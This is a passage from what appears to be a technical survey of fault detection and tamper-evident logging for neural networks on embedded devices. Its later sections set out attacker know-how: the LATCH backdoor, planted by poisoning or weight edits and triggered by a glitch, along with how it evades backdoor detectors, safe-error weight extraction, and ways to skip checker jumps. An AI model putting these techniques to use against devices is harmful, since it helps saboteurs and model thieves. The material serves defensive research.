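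Normal software can't switch off the timer, so an attacker who controls that software can't keep the device running without reporting. If the attacker blocks the connection, the program stops until the verifier answers. The log also survives a software restart, because the prototype stores it in RAM that the restart doesn't clear, and the device sends it as soon as it starts again. This helps detect fault injection, because failed attempts often cause restarts.

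The guarantee is awkward for devices that must react in real time. Caulfield and colleagues suggest a looser rule that lets the program continue until the next report is due. This gives an attacker up to one more timer period, which is five seconds in the prototype.

### What TRACES costs

The prototype runs on a 110 MHz microcontroller. It takes 30.8 KB of program memory and reserves up to 50 KB for the log. The table shows four of the eight test programs.

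| Program | Normal run time | With logging | Log size |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ultrasonic sensor | 0.2 ms | 0.4 ms | 56 bytes |
| GPS | 0.4 ms | 3.0 ms | 2,596 bytes |
| Checksum (crc32) | 1.2 ms | 9.4 ms | 8,204 bytes |
| Binary search | 0.6 ms | 13.4 ms | 12,900 bytes |

Sending and checking the report takes longer than logging. The eight programs took about 12.5 to 268 milliseconds longer from request to final report than they did without a log.

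None of the test programs was a neural network, and a network could produce a much larger log. Each logged branch takes about 4 bytes. If ReLU uses a branch for every activation, a layer with 10,000 activations can add as much as 40 KB, which would nearly fill the log. Sending that much takes over 0.4 seconds at the prototype's connection speed of roughly 92 kB per second. Computing ReLU without branches avoids this, but then the log contains nothing about ReLU.

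### Faults that a control-flow log leaves out

A control-flow log records branches but not data. If a laser changes a weight as it is read from flash, the processor runs the same code with a wrong value. Some ReLU branches may then change, but the verifier can't distinguish this from the effect of a different image, because both paths are valid. To detect the fault, it would have to run the network itself on the same input and compare.

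If the weights are in program memory, a weight that changed in flash before the run would change the hash. But an altered activation, a changed input pixel or a skipped addition would not change the log.

TRACES can miss even a fault in the control flow. To save space, it logs a simple loop only once, at its start, with the planned number of passes. If a glitch ends the loop early, the log still contains the planned number. A neuron's innermost loop, which only multiplies and adds, is one of these simple loops. Gaine and colleagues cut short a loop that runs over whole filters and contains other loops. TRACES counts the actual passes of such loops, so that attack would probably be visible in the log.

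These conclusions are inferred from the design, because Caulfield and colleagues tested it with a software exploit and injected no faults. Their threat model excludes invasive physical attacks and assumes that nobody can disturb the protected part. It does not cover a glitch that makes the processor skip the call to the logging code.

### What a log can reveal to others

A log can expose the people in front of the camera as well as the attacker. Saving the input image with each alarm helps an investigator repeat the inference, but also puts photographs in the log. Even without images, a smart lock's logged outputs and timestamps show who came home and when.

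Hashing protects a sensitive field poorly if the field has few possible values, as Beshane notes. If a log contains the hash of an employee number and the company has 200 employees, anyone can hash all 200 numbers and find the match. For the same reason, Koisser and Sadeghi's claim that their notary can obtain no information about an entry except its timestamp holds only if nobody can guess the entry. Adding a random number to each entry before hashing prevents such guesses.

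A detailed log can also help someone steal the model or evade the detectors. The attack in *SNIFF* recovers a network's weights from its faulty outputs, and a log that keeps the raw scores of every suspicious inference collects such outputs. Logged detector scores and thresholds let an attacker with a spare device see how close each attempt came to an alarm. A record of ReLU branches shows which neurons were active, which depends on both the input and the weights.

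The device can encrypt its log entries with the manufacturer's public key. Nobody can then read them without the matching private key, even after taking over the device.

Manufacturers may also want statistics from many devices. *Separating Intelligence from Inference* (Vinjam and Narukulla, 2025), a position paper on personal AI computers, proposes adding random noise to such figures before they leave the device. The noise averages out over 10,000 devices, so a general rise in alarms stays visible. But it would obscure whether a particular lock had two alarms or five, so it is unsuitable for the records of an investigation.

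### Which logging duties apply in the European Union

Two EU laws require some connected or AI-based products to keep records. In October 2026, neither logging duty applies yet.

The AI Act applies to any provider that sells in the EU, wherever the company is based, according to the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Systems that the Act classes as high-risk must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, according to the European Commission's *Article 12*. The full wording, also in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, requires them to log events that help to identify risks and substantial modifications, and that support monitoring after the sale and during use.

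Article 12 doesn't prescribe hashes, sensor readings or protection against tampering. It is more specific about remote biometric identification systems, which must log the start and end of each use, the database they searched, the input data that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. A designer concerned about privacy would otherwise leave out some of this data.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these duties and changed which products they cover. For embedded devices, the main change is that Article 12 will no longer apply directly to machinery. The European Commission must instead write corresponding requirements into the Machinery Regulation.

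The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act is broader because it covers "products with digital elements", which include most connected devices, with or without AI. Under its Annex I, reproduced in ds.dk's *Cyber Resilience Act and the horizontal standards* (2025), products should record and monitor relevant internal activity, including access to data and changes to data or functions. A failed weight check fits this description well, but a voltage alarm fits less clearly if no data or functions changed.

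| Law | Products | Logging duty applies from |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI Act, Article 12 | High-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as remote biometric identification | 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act, Article 12 | High-risk AI in products under Annex I, Section A, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Machinery Regulation | High-risk AI safety components in machinery, and machinery that is itself high-risk AI | 2 August 2028 at the latest, under rules still to come |
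| Cyber Resilience Act, Annex I | Products with digital elements | 11 December 2027, as adopted in 2024 |

Many embedded networks will fall outside the AI Act's logging duty. Under the 2026 regulation, AI that only assists the user or improves performance does not fulfil a safety function. A component can still count as a safety component if its failure endangers people or property. Models on the market before the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly, and the exemption also covers new units of the same model. High-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

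The Cyber Resilience Act also requires devices to let users opt out of this recording. A device can't easily distinguish its owner from a thief who has physical access to it, so an attacker could use the opt-out to stop the log. This would be harder to do unnoticed if the device required the owner's password and stored a final entry showing that logging was switched off.

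## What do published detection rates mean for a device in the field?

A log is of little use to an investigator if a detector fills it with false alarms. Researchers often report false alarm rates of a few percent. A camera may run its network 30 times a second, or 108,000 times an hour, so a few percent can mean thousands of false alarms an hour if the rate is per run.

### What a 4% false alarm rate counts

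In tests with one to eight random bit flips, Rahaman and colleagues report false alarm rates of 2.9% to 4.2% for BARE-AI, but they don't say what these are percentages of. BARE-AI's algorithm gives a verdict on every input, but the formulas for its activation statistics cover a batch of inputs. The researchers ran 200 random trials per setting. If they had counted whole trials, the rates would be multiples of 0.5%, or of 0.25% if they averaged the two networks, and 2.9% is neither. Each trial therefore probably produced several verdicts, but it is unclear whether a verdict covered one input or a batch.

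For a camera that runs 30 inferences a second, the difference is large:

| What the 4% counts | Consequence |
| --- | --- |
| Inferences | 4,320 false alarms an hour |
| Batches of 32 inferences | 135 false alarms an hour |
| Intact models | 40 of every 1,000 devices raise a false alarm |

Javaheripi and Koushanfar count models. Their false positive rate for HASHTAG is the share of intact models that the detector flags.

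The calculations below assume a false-alarm rate of 4% per inference. BARE-AI can also check a random sample of inferences. Checking one in ten would cut false alarms to 432 an hour but miss nine out of ten faults that last for a single inference.

### How many alarms are real

Suppose an attacker disturbs one inference in a million and the detector catches 95% of these attacks. The share of alarms that are real is

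P(attack | alarm) = p × d / (p × d + (1 − p) × f),

where p is the share of inferences under attack, d is the detection rate and f is the false alarm rate. With p = 0.000001, d = 0.95 and f = 0.04, about one alarm in 42,000 is real. The operator would get one real alarm roughly every ten hours.

Raising the detection rate would barely help, because even if the detector caught every attack, only one alarm in 40,000 would be real. For half of the alarms to be real, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about one in a million.

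The attack rate is an assumption, and attacks aren't spread evenly over time. Most devices are never attacked, so every alarm they raise is false. If an attacker disturbs every inference, the alarm rate jumps from 4% to 95%, which is hard to overlook. The calculation applies best to an attacker who needs just one well-timed fault, for instance to open a door.

### Raising the threshold

A higher alarm threshold reduces false alarms but also reduces detection. Suppose clean readings follow a bell curve and a fault raises the reading by 3.4 standard deviations. With the threshold 1.75 standard deviations above the mean, the detector has a false alarm rate of 4% and catches 95% of the faults. To limit the camera to one false alarm a day, the threshold has to rise to 4.94 standard deviations, where the detector catches only about 6% of the faults.

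Confirming such a low false alarm rate takes a lot of clean data. If errors are independent, the camera would have to run for three days (7.8 million inferences) without a false alarm to show with 95% confidence that the true rate is below one a day. After 200 clean inferences without a false alarm, the true rate could still be as high as 1.5%.

### Waiting for several alarms

The device can also wait for three alarms in a row before reacting. If errors are independent, the probability of three consecutive false alarms is 0.04³, or 0.000064. The device would then react to false alarms about seven times an hour instead of 4,320.

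But if dusk or a dirty lens causes a false alarm on one camera frame, the next frame looks almost the same and will probably cause another. Suppose the overall rate is still 4%, but a frame that follows a false alarm has an 80% chance of causing one too. The camera would then produce about 550 runs of three or more consecutive false alarms an hour.

Misses can repeat in the same way. If a persistent fault barely changes the activations, the detector may miss it every time.

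The rule also misses nearly every fault that lasts for one inference. Such a fault causes at most one real alarm, so the rule triggers only if neighbouring frames add two false ones. If errors are independent, that happens less than 0.5% of the time.

Counting alarms over a longer window lets the device detect a fault even if the detector misses some frames. If the device counts alarms over each second, or 30 frames, and reacts to ten or more, independent false alarms would trigger a reaction about once every 11 weeks. Damaged weights that raise an alarm on 70% of frames would cause about 21 alarms in the same window. However, this delays the reaction by up to a second or so, during which the device may already have acted on wrong answers.

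### Following an alarm with an exact check

An exact check, such as a hash of the weights, almost never raises an alarm on intact data, though it can if the stored reference is out of date or a fault disturbs the check itself. A detector with a 4% false alarm rate per inference, running at about 30 inferences per second, would raise 3.1 million false alarms in a 30-day month.

The two kinds of check work well together. If hashing the weights takes 50 milliseconds, as in the earlier example of a 1 MB model, hashing them after each of the 4,320 false alarms in an hour takes 216 seconds, or 6% of the time. A matching hash doesn't rule out a transient fault, though.

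The effect of a false alarm therefore depends on how the device responds. DeepDyve repeats the main inference whenever its smaller checker network disagrees with the result. Abumandour and colleagues found that it flagged 9% of inputs in normal operation, with a checker half the size of the main network. On the camera, that would be 9,720 alarms an hour. An operator could not handle nearly that many, but DeepDyve only has to run one extra inference for each.

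### Why published rates can't be ranked

Detection rates differ in what they count as well.

| Method | What the rate measures | Reported rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| RADAR | Bit flips detected | 96% |
| HASHTAG | Attacked models detected | 100% for ResNet-18 |
| DOC, first step only | Wrong answers detected | 98.53% |
| DOC, first step only | Dangerous faults detected | 17.22% |
| Accelerator by Maji and colleagues | Attack attempts detected | 100% |
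| PrometheusFree, for optical neural networks | Reduction in the attacker's success | 92.3% to 95.3% |

Velčický and colleagues compare HASHTAG's 100% detection rate favourably with RADAR's, although the two rates measure different things. The figures for PrometheusFree, which Hommes and colleagues cite, also depend on how often the attack worked without the defence.

DOC needlessly interrupted 1.04% of the faulty runs, and Turco and colleagues call these interruptions "false negatives" in one place and "false positives" in another. They consider false alarms on an intact network negligible because the threshold is six standard deviations above the mean. That is right if the values are normally distributed, but with other distributions up to 2.7% of clean values can exceed the threshold. At that rate, the camera would raise about 2,900 false alarms an hour.

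The choice of faults matters just as much. *RAPID-DNN* (2026) notes that the damage depends strongly on the fault's location, the bit's significance and the number format. *TreeFI* (2026) adds that it also depends on the value being corrupted. Flipping the top exponent bit of a 32-bit weight makes 0.5 enormous but turns 2.5 into almost zero. Two researchers who flip the same bit in different networks may therefore be testing very different errors.

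### Simulated faults and physical faults

Most researchers simulate faults because simulation is fast and repeatable. One method changes values inside the network's software, and a slower one changes processor registers while the program runs. *Evaluating Different Fault Injection Abstractions on the Assessment of DNN SW Hardening* (2024) compares the two on networks with software protection and reports that most studies use the first and neglect its inaccuracy.

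A simulation also starts with a fault that has already happened. *Characterizing a Neutron-Induced Fault Model for Deep Neural Networks* (2022) explains that simulation shows how an error spreads, while exposing a chip to a particle beam shows how often errors occur. Neither method shows how often somebody will attack a device, so p in the formula above remains a guess.

Tests that only flip weights also leave out much of what real attacks do. Hommes and colleagues list 17 earlier physical experiments, six of which made the processor skip instructions. Kučerák and colleagues point out that simulated flips in weights and activations can't reproduce a fault in the program counter, the register that holds the address of the next instruction.

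Only a few of the detectors in this report have faced physical faults:

| Detector | Physical test | Workload |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Parity and cipher sensor, Maji and colleagues | Electromagnetic pulses | Neural network |
| Repeated copying, Hommes and colleagues | Electromagnetic pulses | Copying of a network's input |
| Watchdog, Kučerák and colleagues | Electromagnetic pulses | Neural network |
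| RP2350 timing detectors, IOActive | Voltage glitches | Counting loop |
| Timing detectors, Askeland and colleagues | Clock glitches | Encryption circuit |

The clock-glitch classifier also used real glitches, but it sorted recordings afterwards rather than protecting a running device. The published tests of RADAR, HASHTAG, DeepNcode, BARE-AI, DOC and MAED used only simulated faults.

### Tests by other researchers

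No public benchmark seems to run several detectors on the same device against the same physical faults. *From Glitches to Leaks* says current evaluation frameworks overlook physical attacks on AI inference. A few researchers have tested other people's defences, but apparently always with simulated bit flips.

Abumandour and colleagues, who tested DeepDyve, also tested Ranger, a defence that clips activations to the largest values found in a sample of the training data. Ranger did not reduce the success of their attack on any of six 8-bit networks. In 91% of the layers, Ranger's limits were the same as those of the 8-bit format, so clipping changed nothing in those layers. A defence that works with floating-point numbers may therefore do nothing on a microcontroller running an 8-bit network.

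RADAR did better in *Hessian-aware Training for Enhancing DNNs Resilience to Parameter Corruptions* (2025), which reports that it restored a normally trained ResNet-18 to 60.18% accuracy after 15 random bit flips. That is close to the 61% to 66% that RADAR's developers reported after ten targeted flips. The result supports their claims about repair but doesn't measure how often RADAR detects an attack.

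*Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization* (2025) presents the attack on sign bits and reports that it fully or largely bypassed the existing defences it was tried against. BARE-AI's developers report detecting the same attack on image classifiers with over 95% accuracy. Both groups tested their own inventions, so a third party should repeat the tests.

### What a fair test would include

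*Fault Injections in System Design and Verification* (Güneysu, 2025) lists efficient validation of countermeasures as an open research question on fault injection. A useful test for embedded networks could still start from existing methods.

The test should begin with clean operation, using the same network, number format and detector version as the product. It should last for days and cover the expected temperatures, supply voltages and changes in the input, such as dusk or rain. The result should be reported as false alarms per hour, along with the number of inferences tested. Temperature can also affect the attacks. When Kučerák and colleagues let their device get hot enough to slow itself down, its fault rates changed noticeably between trials. They added a fan but did not log the room temperature.

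The next step is to inject physical faults, using at least two methods, into the device with and without the detector. *Systematic Use of Random Self-Reducibility against Physical Attacks* (2024) describes a simple procedure, though for computations other than neural networks. The researchers glitched each function 1,280 times, with five attempts for every combination of start time and duration, and sorted the results into correct outputs, wrong outputs and board resets. They counted every wrong output as a successful fault, even if an attacker could not have used it. Simulated faults can then cover rare cases, if they resemble the physical ones.

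Detection rates should be reported separately for each type of fault. Suppose 1,000 faults consist of 900 crashes and 100 silent wrong answers, and the detector catches all the crashes but only 40 of the wrong answers. Its detection rate is 94% overall but only 40% for silent wrong answers. The size of the missed errors also matters, and *Artificial neural networks for online error detection* (2021), which covers a detector for general programs, reports it alongside the detection rates.

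Showing that a detector misses less than 1% of one type of fault takes about 300 such faults without a miss. In the microcontroller glitch trials described earlier, 1.35% of attempts caused a fault, so 300 faults would take about 22,000 attempts. At five seconds each, that is 31 hours of automated testing.

A second team should then attack the device with full knowledge of the detector, including its thresholds, and a spare device to practise on. The team should have fixed limits on time and attempts, and be allowed to attack the detector itself. The report should state how much damage the undetected attacks did, because an attack that evades detection by doing almost nothing should not count as much of a success.

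For each detected fault, the report should give the delay before the alarm and the number of wrong answers the device sent out during that delay. The added run time, memory and energy should come from the same device and the same detector as the detection rates. BARE-AI's published figures don't meet this condition because they come from two different detectors.

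## What can a well-resourced physical attacker still do?

In a fair test, the attacking team gets a spare device, knowledge of the detector and a fixed number of attempts. A real attacker may also have a spare device and know the detector, but with no limit on attempts.

| Advantage | What it allows |
| --- | --- |
| Possession | Opening the case, controlling the power, restarting the device at will, keeping it offline |
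| Spare devices | Practising where the target's log records nothing; destroying a few chips |
| Time | Repeating an attack that rarely works |
| Equipment | Faults in a small area, or several in quick succession |
| Knowledge of the defence | Choosing a fault that no detector on the device covers |

Attackers have used these advantages against commercial products. Liu and colleagues list attacks that used voltage or clock glitches against a smart meter, a Starlink satellite terminal and a games console, electromagnetic pulses against car control units, and lasers against cryptocurrency wallets. Researchers have also aimed a million-dollar X-ray beam at a single transistor.

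### LATCH: a fault that triggers a hidden backdoor

LATCH, a backdoor attack by Hommes and colleagues, combines tampering with the network before installation and a brief fault later. The attacker uses a spare board to find a fault that changes one byte of the computation to a predictable value. Someone with access to the network then trains or edits it to react to that value. The device works normally until the attacker injects the fault, and then it reports the class the attacker chose.

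The researchers planted the backdoor either by poisoning 10% of the training data or by editing the finished weights, which needs no training data. They tested faults in three places: the copying of the input image, the first convolutional layer and the second. In the layers, the fault typically set one activation to 127, the largest signed 8-bit value.

The table shows how often an attempt produced the intended fault. MNIST is a collection of handwritten digits.

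| Images | Where the fault acts | Electromagnetic pulse | Voltage glitch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | Copying of the input | 34.3% | 32.2% |
| MNIST | First layer | 20.2% | 99.9% |
| MNIST | Second layer | 17.8% | 100% |
| MNIST | One instruction in the second layer | 13.0% | Not tested |
| CIFAR-10 | Second layer | 5.8% | 100% |

Once the fault occurred, the backdoor worked every time. Even at the 13% rate, the first success took a median of six attempts. The bench restarted the board automatically whenever it stopped responding, so failed attempts took little effort.

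Without a fault, the poisoned MNIST networks were over 99% accurate and the edited one was 97.4% accurate. The same kind of fault had no noticeable effect on a network without a backdoor, so the earlier tampering is essential. LATCH is therefore a demanding attack, because it requires access to the network before installation and to the device afterwards. The researchers also modified the program to signal when the targeted step began. A finished product has no such signal, and they expect its absence to make the attack harder but not impossible.

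### How backdoor detectors performed against LATCH

Hommes and colleagues tried four established backdoor detectors:

- **Neural Cleanse** looks for an unusually small change to the input that forces images into one class.
- **STRIP** blends an incoming image with other images and rejects it if the answer hardly varies.
- **Activation Clustering** groups activations to separate poisoned examples from clean ones.
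- **ABS** stimulates individual neurons and looks for an abnormally strong effect on the answer.

| Location of the trigger | Detectors that found it, MNIST | Detectors that found it, CIFAR-10 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Input pixel | 4 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| First layer | 3 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Second layer | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 |

Most of these methods look for a trigger in the input, but a fault in the second layer doesn't change the image. Neural Cleanse sometimes flagged the wrong class.

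Hommes and colleagues then adapted STRIP by injecting the fault during its test. The adapted version detected the backdoor almost perfectly but wrongly rejected about 100% of the inputs it tested. This is probably because the fault makes a backdoored network give the same answer for every image, so the test result depends on the network rather than the image. The adaptation also requires knowing where the fault will act and what value it will produce. The researchers consider these strong assumptions but believe a better-balanced version is possible.

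A test for deciding whether to reject the whole network could be more useful before installation. Suppose a network has 20,000 activations, and a developer sets each one to 127 in turn while classifying 20 images. That takes 400,000 inferences, or about seven minutes at 1,000 per second. If one activation sends every image to the same class, the developer should reject the network. Trying all 256 values would take about 28 hours. Trying every pair of activations with a single value would take 46 days, so a backdoor that needs two simultaneous faults could go undetected. Hommes and colleagues did not try this test.

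### Faults too small or too ordinary to flag

All four methods look for backdoors. The team tested its attack against only one fault detector, the repeated copying described earlier, so the others have to be judged from their designs.

Checking the weights against a hash taken at installation would not reveal the backdoor, because the hash was computed from the backdoored weights. A hash of the developer's original copy would reveal later edits to the weights, but not a network trained on poisoned data. Hommes and colleagues contrast LATCH with two attacks, OneFlip and SOLEFLIP, that plant a backdoor by flipping a single bit in the weights. A weight check could detect that flip.

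An activation monitor would have little to detect either. The value 127 is within the normal range, and one changed value among thousands barely affects a layer's sparsity or entropy. Lowering the alarm threshold enough to detect this change would probably cause many false alarms.

The best defense is an exact check of the computation, because detection then doesn't depend on the size of the error. Stored column sums should detect a wrong multiplication in a convolutional layer with moderate overhead. They would miss an activation that changes after the check, so the device should also verify values when it stores them and when it reads them back. Repeating the multiply-and-add instruction with random numbers adds far more overhead. Hommes and colleagues' version needs ten instructions instead of one, which they estimate would slow the network by about a factor of ten.

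### Attacks that need no weights

Keeping the weights secret may not stop an attacker from choosing damaging faults, because CoarseHammer, an attack by Abumandour and colleagues, works with a flip in any bit of the 32-bit biases.

This makes the attack practical on memory that rarely fails. In simulated DRAM where only one bit in 100 million could flip, CoarseHammer reduced image and speech classifiers to chance accuracy in up to 84% of runs. Three earlier attacks that depend on specific bits never succeeded on this memory. Continuing to train the networks during the attack didn't reliably repair the damage. Of six networks tested this way, four fell to chance accuracy in every run, and the average accuracy of the other two fell below 25%.

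The team also attacked a real desktop computer, where the median accuracy of ResNet-50 fell from 96% to about 22%. With the same settings, fewer than 3% of the runs on image and speech classifiers crashed, so a log of crashes would contain little evidence of the attack.

CoarseHammer uses Rowhammer from a program on the same machine, not a physical probe, and leaves other injection methods to future work. But Gaine and colleagues showed with a laser that physical faults can reach biases.

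Hiding the weights is therefore a weak defence against sabotage. The remedy is to include the biases in every hash and checksum. Limiting the activations helped much less. With separate limits for each channel, the attack's success rate fell from 89.8% to 66.5% on ResNet-50 but stayed above 96% on the other five networks.

### Faults between checks

An attacker who knows when a device checks its memory can inject a fault just after a check. If the weights are in RAM, restarting the device before the next check removes the evidence, because the device loads a clean copy from flash.

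*Single-bit Laser Fault Model in NOR Flash Memories* reports that a laser can corrupt both code and data from flash memory without changing the stored contents, in chips from two manufacturers. A later hash of the flash would therefore pass for both the program and the weights. The faults affected single bits even though the laser spot was far larger than a memory cell, so an attacker may not need the most precise optics.

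Checking weights at random times helps little against a fault that lasts for one inference, so it is better to check them as part of each inference. The device can copy a layer's weights from flash to RAM, hash that copy and compute from it. A fault during the copying then changes the hash. The device should also recheck the RAM copy before it acts on an important answer, such as one that opens a door. Neither step detects a fault in the arithmetic, which needs a separate check.

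### Faults in the checker or in the decision that follows it

Many checks end with a comparison and a jump. If the values differ, the program jumps to the alarm. If a fault makes the processor skip that jump, the program continues as though the check had passed.

Hommes and colleagues describe how an attacker could defeat their own countermeasure. It loads each byte twice and compares the copies, so an attacker must cause two faults in quick succession, either to put the same wrong value in both copies or to corrupt one copy and disturb the comparison. The team's pulse generator recovered too slowly for this, but they name a commercial one that should be fast enough. For the protected multiply-and-add instruction, they found in simulation eight pairs of instructions that an attacker could skip to defeat the check.

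A third copy forces the attacker to inject more faults. If each fault works 13% of the time and the faults are independent, two succeed together in 1.7% of attempts and three in 0.2%. Most failed attempts would also trigger an alarm. But the voltage glitches in the convolutional layers worked almost every time, and at that success rate extra copies offer little protection against an attacker who can inject faults quickly enough.

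Other protections have failed in similar ways. *Physical security of deep learning on edge devices* reports that a fault was used to bypass a countermeasure against model theft. Hommes and colleagues cite a 2023 attack that used several glitches to defeat the glitch protections of TrustZone-M. *TRACES* relies on this ARM feature to keep its log safe from ordinary software.

Corrupting a checker doesn't always stop it from detecting an attack. Abumandour and colleagues attacked DeepDyve by flipping 20 bits in the main network and 20 in the smaller checker network. DeepDyve then flagged nearly every input, because two randomly damaged networks rarely agree. To avoid detection, an attacker would have to make both networks give the same wrong answer.

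The attacker may not need to alter the network, either. In a door lock, a fault that skips the program's decision about whether to send the "open" command could open the door with every weight and activation intact, so none of the network checks would detect it.

The best defense is to avoid relying on a single jump instruction or bit. If the device stores "pass" as 1 and "fail" as 0, one bit flip reverses the result. Storing them as two 32-bit patterns that differ in every position raises that to 32 flips. The lock can also make the decision twice, in different parts of the program, with the motor controller requiring both results. Running the second decision on another chip makes the two more independent. Deliberately injecting an error from time to time tests whether the checker still raises an alarm.

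### The attackers that BARE-AI excludes

In BARE-AI's threat model, Rahaman and colleagues assume the attacker may know the network's weights and the monitor's full design, and may choose the inputs. They explicitly exclude attackers who can probe or modify the chip, read or change the monitor's memory, or run code in the trusted firmware that configures the monitor.

They then list three cases in which the protection may fail:

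- An attacker who takes control of the trusted firmware can reach the monitor's settings. BARE-AI then adds nothing to the platform's own security.
- A malicious circuit added during design or manufacture can bypass the monitor.
- Microprobing, which means touching the chip's internal wires with fine needles, is outside the threat model.

Faults injected from outside the chip are a less obvious gap. The paper lists lasers, electromagnetic pulses and voltage glitches among ways to flip weights. But its argument that the monitor is safe from the same attack applies only to Rowhammer, which can't reach the on-chip memory and registers that hold the monitor's data. Lasers can reach them, and Abumandour and colleagues cite experiments in which lasers corrupted on-chip memory.

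Rahaman and colleagues propose low-overhead ways to strengthen the monitor. Three copies of the detector with a majority vote would add less than 4% to the area of even the smallest accelerator they considered. The device could also compare the detector's parameters with a reference value in permanent on-chip storage, and withhold the answer if they differ. Three copies should withstand a laser that hits one of them, but a voltage glitch could disturb all three at once.

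### Logs cut short by removing power

An attacker who cuts the power at the right moment can keep an alarm out of the log and gain extra attempts. If the device updates its stored alarm count only after detecting a fault, the attacker can cut the power before the new count reaches flash, so the next attempt starts from the old count.

The best defence against an attacker who cuts the power early is for the device to record that an operation has started before running it, and that it has finished afterwards. After an interruption, the device counts any unfinished operation as a possible attack, so cutting the power still uses up one of the attacker's attempts.

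This works for a lock but not for every inference of a camera. Suppose the device clears one bit of flash per mark and must erase a 4 KB page once all 32,768 bits are used. At two marks per opening, a lock that opens 20 times a day needs about 146,000 marks in ten years, or roughly five pages. At two marks per inference, a camera that runs 30 inferences per second would fill a page every nine minutes and soon wear out the flash, though it can still count unfinished sessions.

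Records on a device don't help the manufacturer if the attacker never reconnects it. A server can detect that an installed lock has stopped reporting, but a spare bought for practice may never have been online. The manufacturer then sees only the final attack and none of the preparation.

### Alarms and unchanged answers that leak information

An attacker can learn about a secret weight even from a fault that changes nothing. If a laser forces one bit of the weight to 1 and the network's answer stays the same, that bit may already have been 1. For a weight of 12, stored as 00001100, forcing the fourth bit from the right to 1 has no effect because it is already 1, while forcing the top bit to 1 changes the weight to −116.

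Researchers call this a safe-error attack. *Fault Injection and Safe-Error Attack for Extraction of Embedded Neural Network Models* (Hector, Moëllic and colleagues, 2023) applies it to stealing a network. CEA's *Tighter AI requirements call for new safety and security assessment tools* explains that comparing a protected model's decisions with and without faults helps an attacker discover parameter values. *Single-bit Laser Fault Model in NOR Flash Memories* also describes a safe-error attack on AES encryption, so the keys that protect weights or logs could leak in a similar way.

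An attacker can try to learn the value of a weight bit by forcing it to 1 and watching whether the network's answer changes. An unchanged answer is ambiguous, because many weights barely affect any given answer. An exact check can remove this ambiguity. If it raises an alarm whenever the forced bit changes, an alarm means the bit was 0 and silence means it was 1. A more sensitive detector may therefore give the attacker better information.

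The clothing classifier that Gaine and colleagues attacked has about 567,000 bits of parameters. If half are 0 and the device locks after ten alarms, an attacker learns about 20 bits per device and would need about 28,000 devices to read them all. Without a limit on alarms, one device might be enough. An attacker who only wants a good imitation of the network needs far fewer bits.

Withholding wrong answers helps against attacks such as *SNIFF*, which calculates weights from faulty outputs. To also hide that it detected a fault, the device can repeat the computation and return the correct answer. The response must take the same time whether or not a fault occurred, so the device must always allow time for a second run.

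BARE-AI sends only its verdict off the chip, and optionally the number of the suspicious layer. Each device has its own threshold, so what an attacker learns from a spare device is less useful against the target. Rahaman and colleagues have not yet measured whether the monitor's power use or electromagnetic emissions reveal more.

### Why the device has to limit attempts

Suppose a detector misses 0.25% of effective faults, meaning those that do what the attacker wants. If misses are independent, the chance of at least one in 1,000 tries is

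1 − 0.9975¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.92.

With a detection rate of 99.75%, an attacker who causes 1,000 effective faults has a 92% chance that at least one goes undetected. At the 13% fault rate in the LATCH experiment, causing that many would take about 7,700 attempts, or roughly 11 hours at five seconds each.

| Device locks after | Chance of at least one undetected fault |
| --- | --- |
| 1 alarm | 0.25% |
| 10 alarms | 2.5% |
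| 100 alarms | 22% |
| Never, with 1,000 effective faults | 92% |

Locking at the first alarm gives the best protection, but it requires a detector with almost no false alarms. At one false alarm per million inferences, a camera that runs 30 inferences per second would lock itself after about nine hours on average. Anyone with a pulse generator could also disable the device on purpose.

A growing delay is a gentler option. If the device waits one second after the first alarm and doubles the wait each time, 20 alarms take about 12 days. If a day without alarms resets the delay, an attacker gets about a dozen tries a day, so 1,000 tries take more than two months. This assumes that a restart doesn't erase the delay.

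The calculation assumes that every effective fault has the same chance of escaping detection. An attacker who finds a fault outside the detector's coverage may succeed on the first try, and a limit on alarms would not prevent this. Spare devices can help the attacker find such faults, even if the target is one particular door.

If every device contains what the attacker wants, the attacker can also use spare devices to regain the lost tries. With a 0.25% chance of success per device, 277 devices give a 50% chance of at least one success. At $20 each, they cost about $5,500. Giving each device its own keys prevents one compromised device from revealing the others' keys, but the weights are usually the same in every device.

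## How do detection and logging fit with secure boot, encryption and tamper resistance?

An attacker with many spare devices still has to open each one, reach the chip and get past the start-up checks. Older protections such as tamper resistance and secure boot affect how much effort each attempt takes, and detection is for the attempts that get past them.

*Platform Firmware Resiliency Guidelines* (Regenscheid, 2017), a draft for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), divides such measures into three groups. Protection prevents changes to code and important data, detection finds changes that happen anyway, and recovery restores a correct state. NIST kept this division in the final version, SP 800-193, in 2018. The draft deals with firmware in PCs, servers and network equipment, but the same division works for a neural network's weights.

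### Enclosures and certificates

A tamper-resistant enclosure keeps the attacker's tools away from the chip, which matters a great deal for electromagnetic pulses. Kučerák and colleagues took the case off the Neural Compute Stick before they attacked it. Their small coils corrupted results mostly at less than about 0.5 mm from the chip package and above about 350 volts. A case that held the coil several millimetres away would probably have stopped pulses of that strength. Their larger coil caused only hangs at high voltage, which are easy to detect.

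A simple enclosure only leaves evidence, such as a torn seal. A better one surrounds the electronics with hard resin or a mesh of fine wires. If a wire in the mesh breaks, the device erases its keys. The mesh needs a battery, because an attacker would otherwise cut the power before drilling.

An enclosure can block an attack before any fault occurs, but it doesn't stop Rowhammer, and it stops glitches through the power cable only if the device filters its supply inside the case. Kučerák and colleagues consider shielding and supply filtering out of reach for a company that buys a finished accelerator, although such a company can still design the case that houses it.

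Certificates give a rough idea of how much physical attack a part can withstand.

| Scheme | Products | Physical attacks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FIPS 140-3 | Cryptographic modules | Evidence of tampering from level 2, key erasure when a cover opens at level 3, fault injection at level 4 |
| Common Criteria | Many, including smart-card chips | Laboratories rate attacks by time, skill, knowledge, equipment and access to samples; the top grade, AVA_VAN.5, assumes a highly capable attacker |
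| PSA Certified | Embedded chips | Physical attacks from level 3 |

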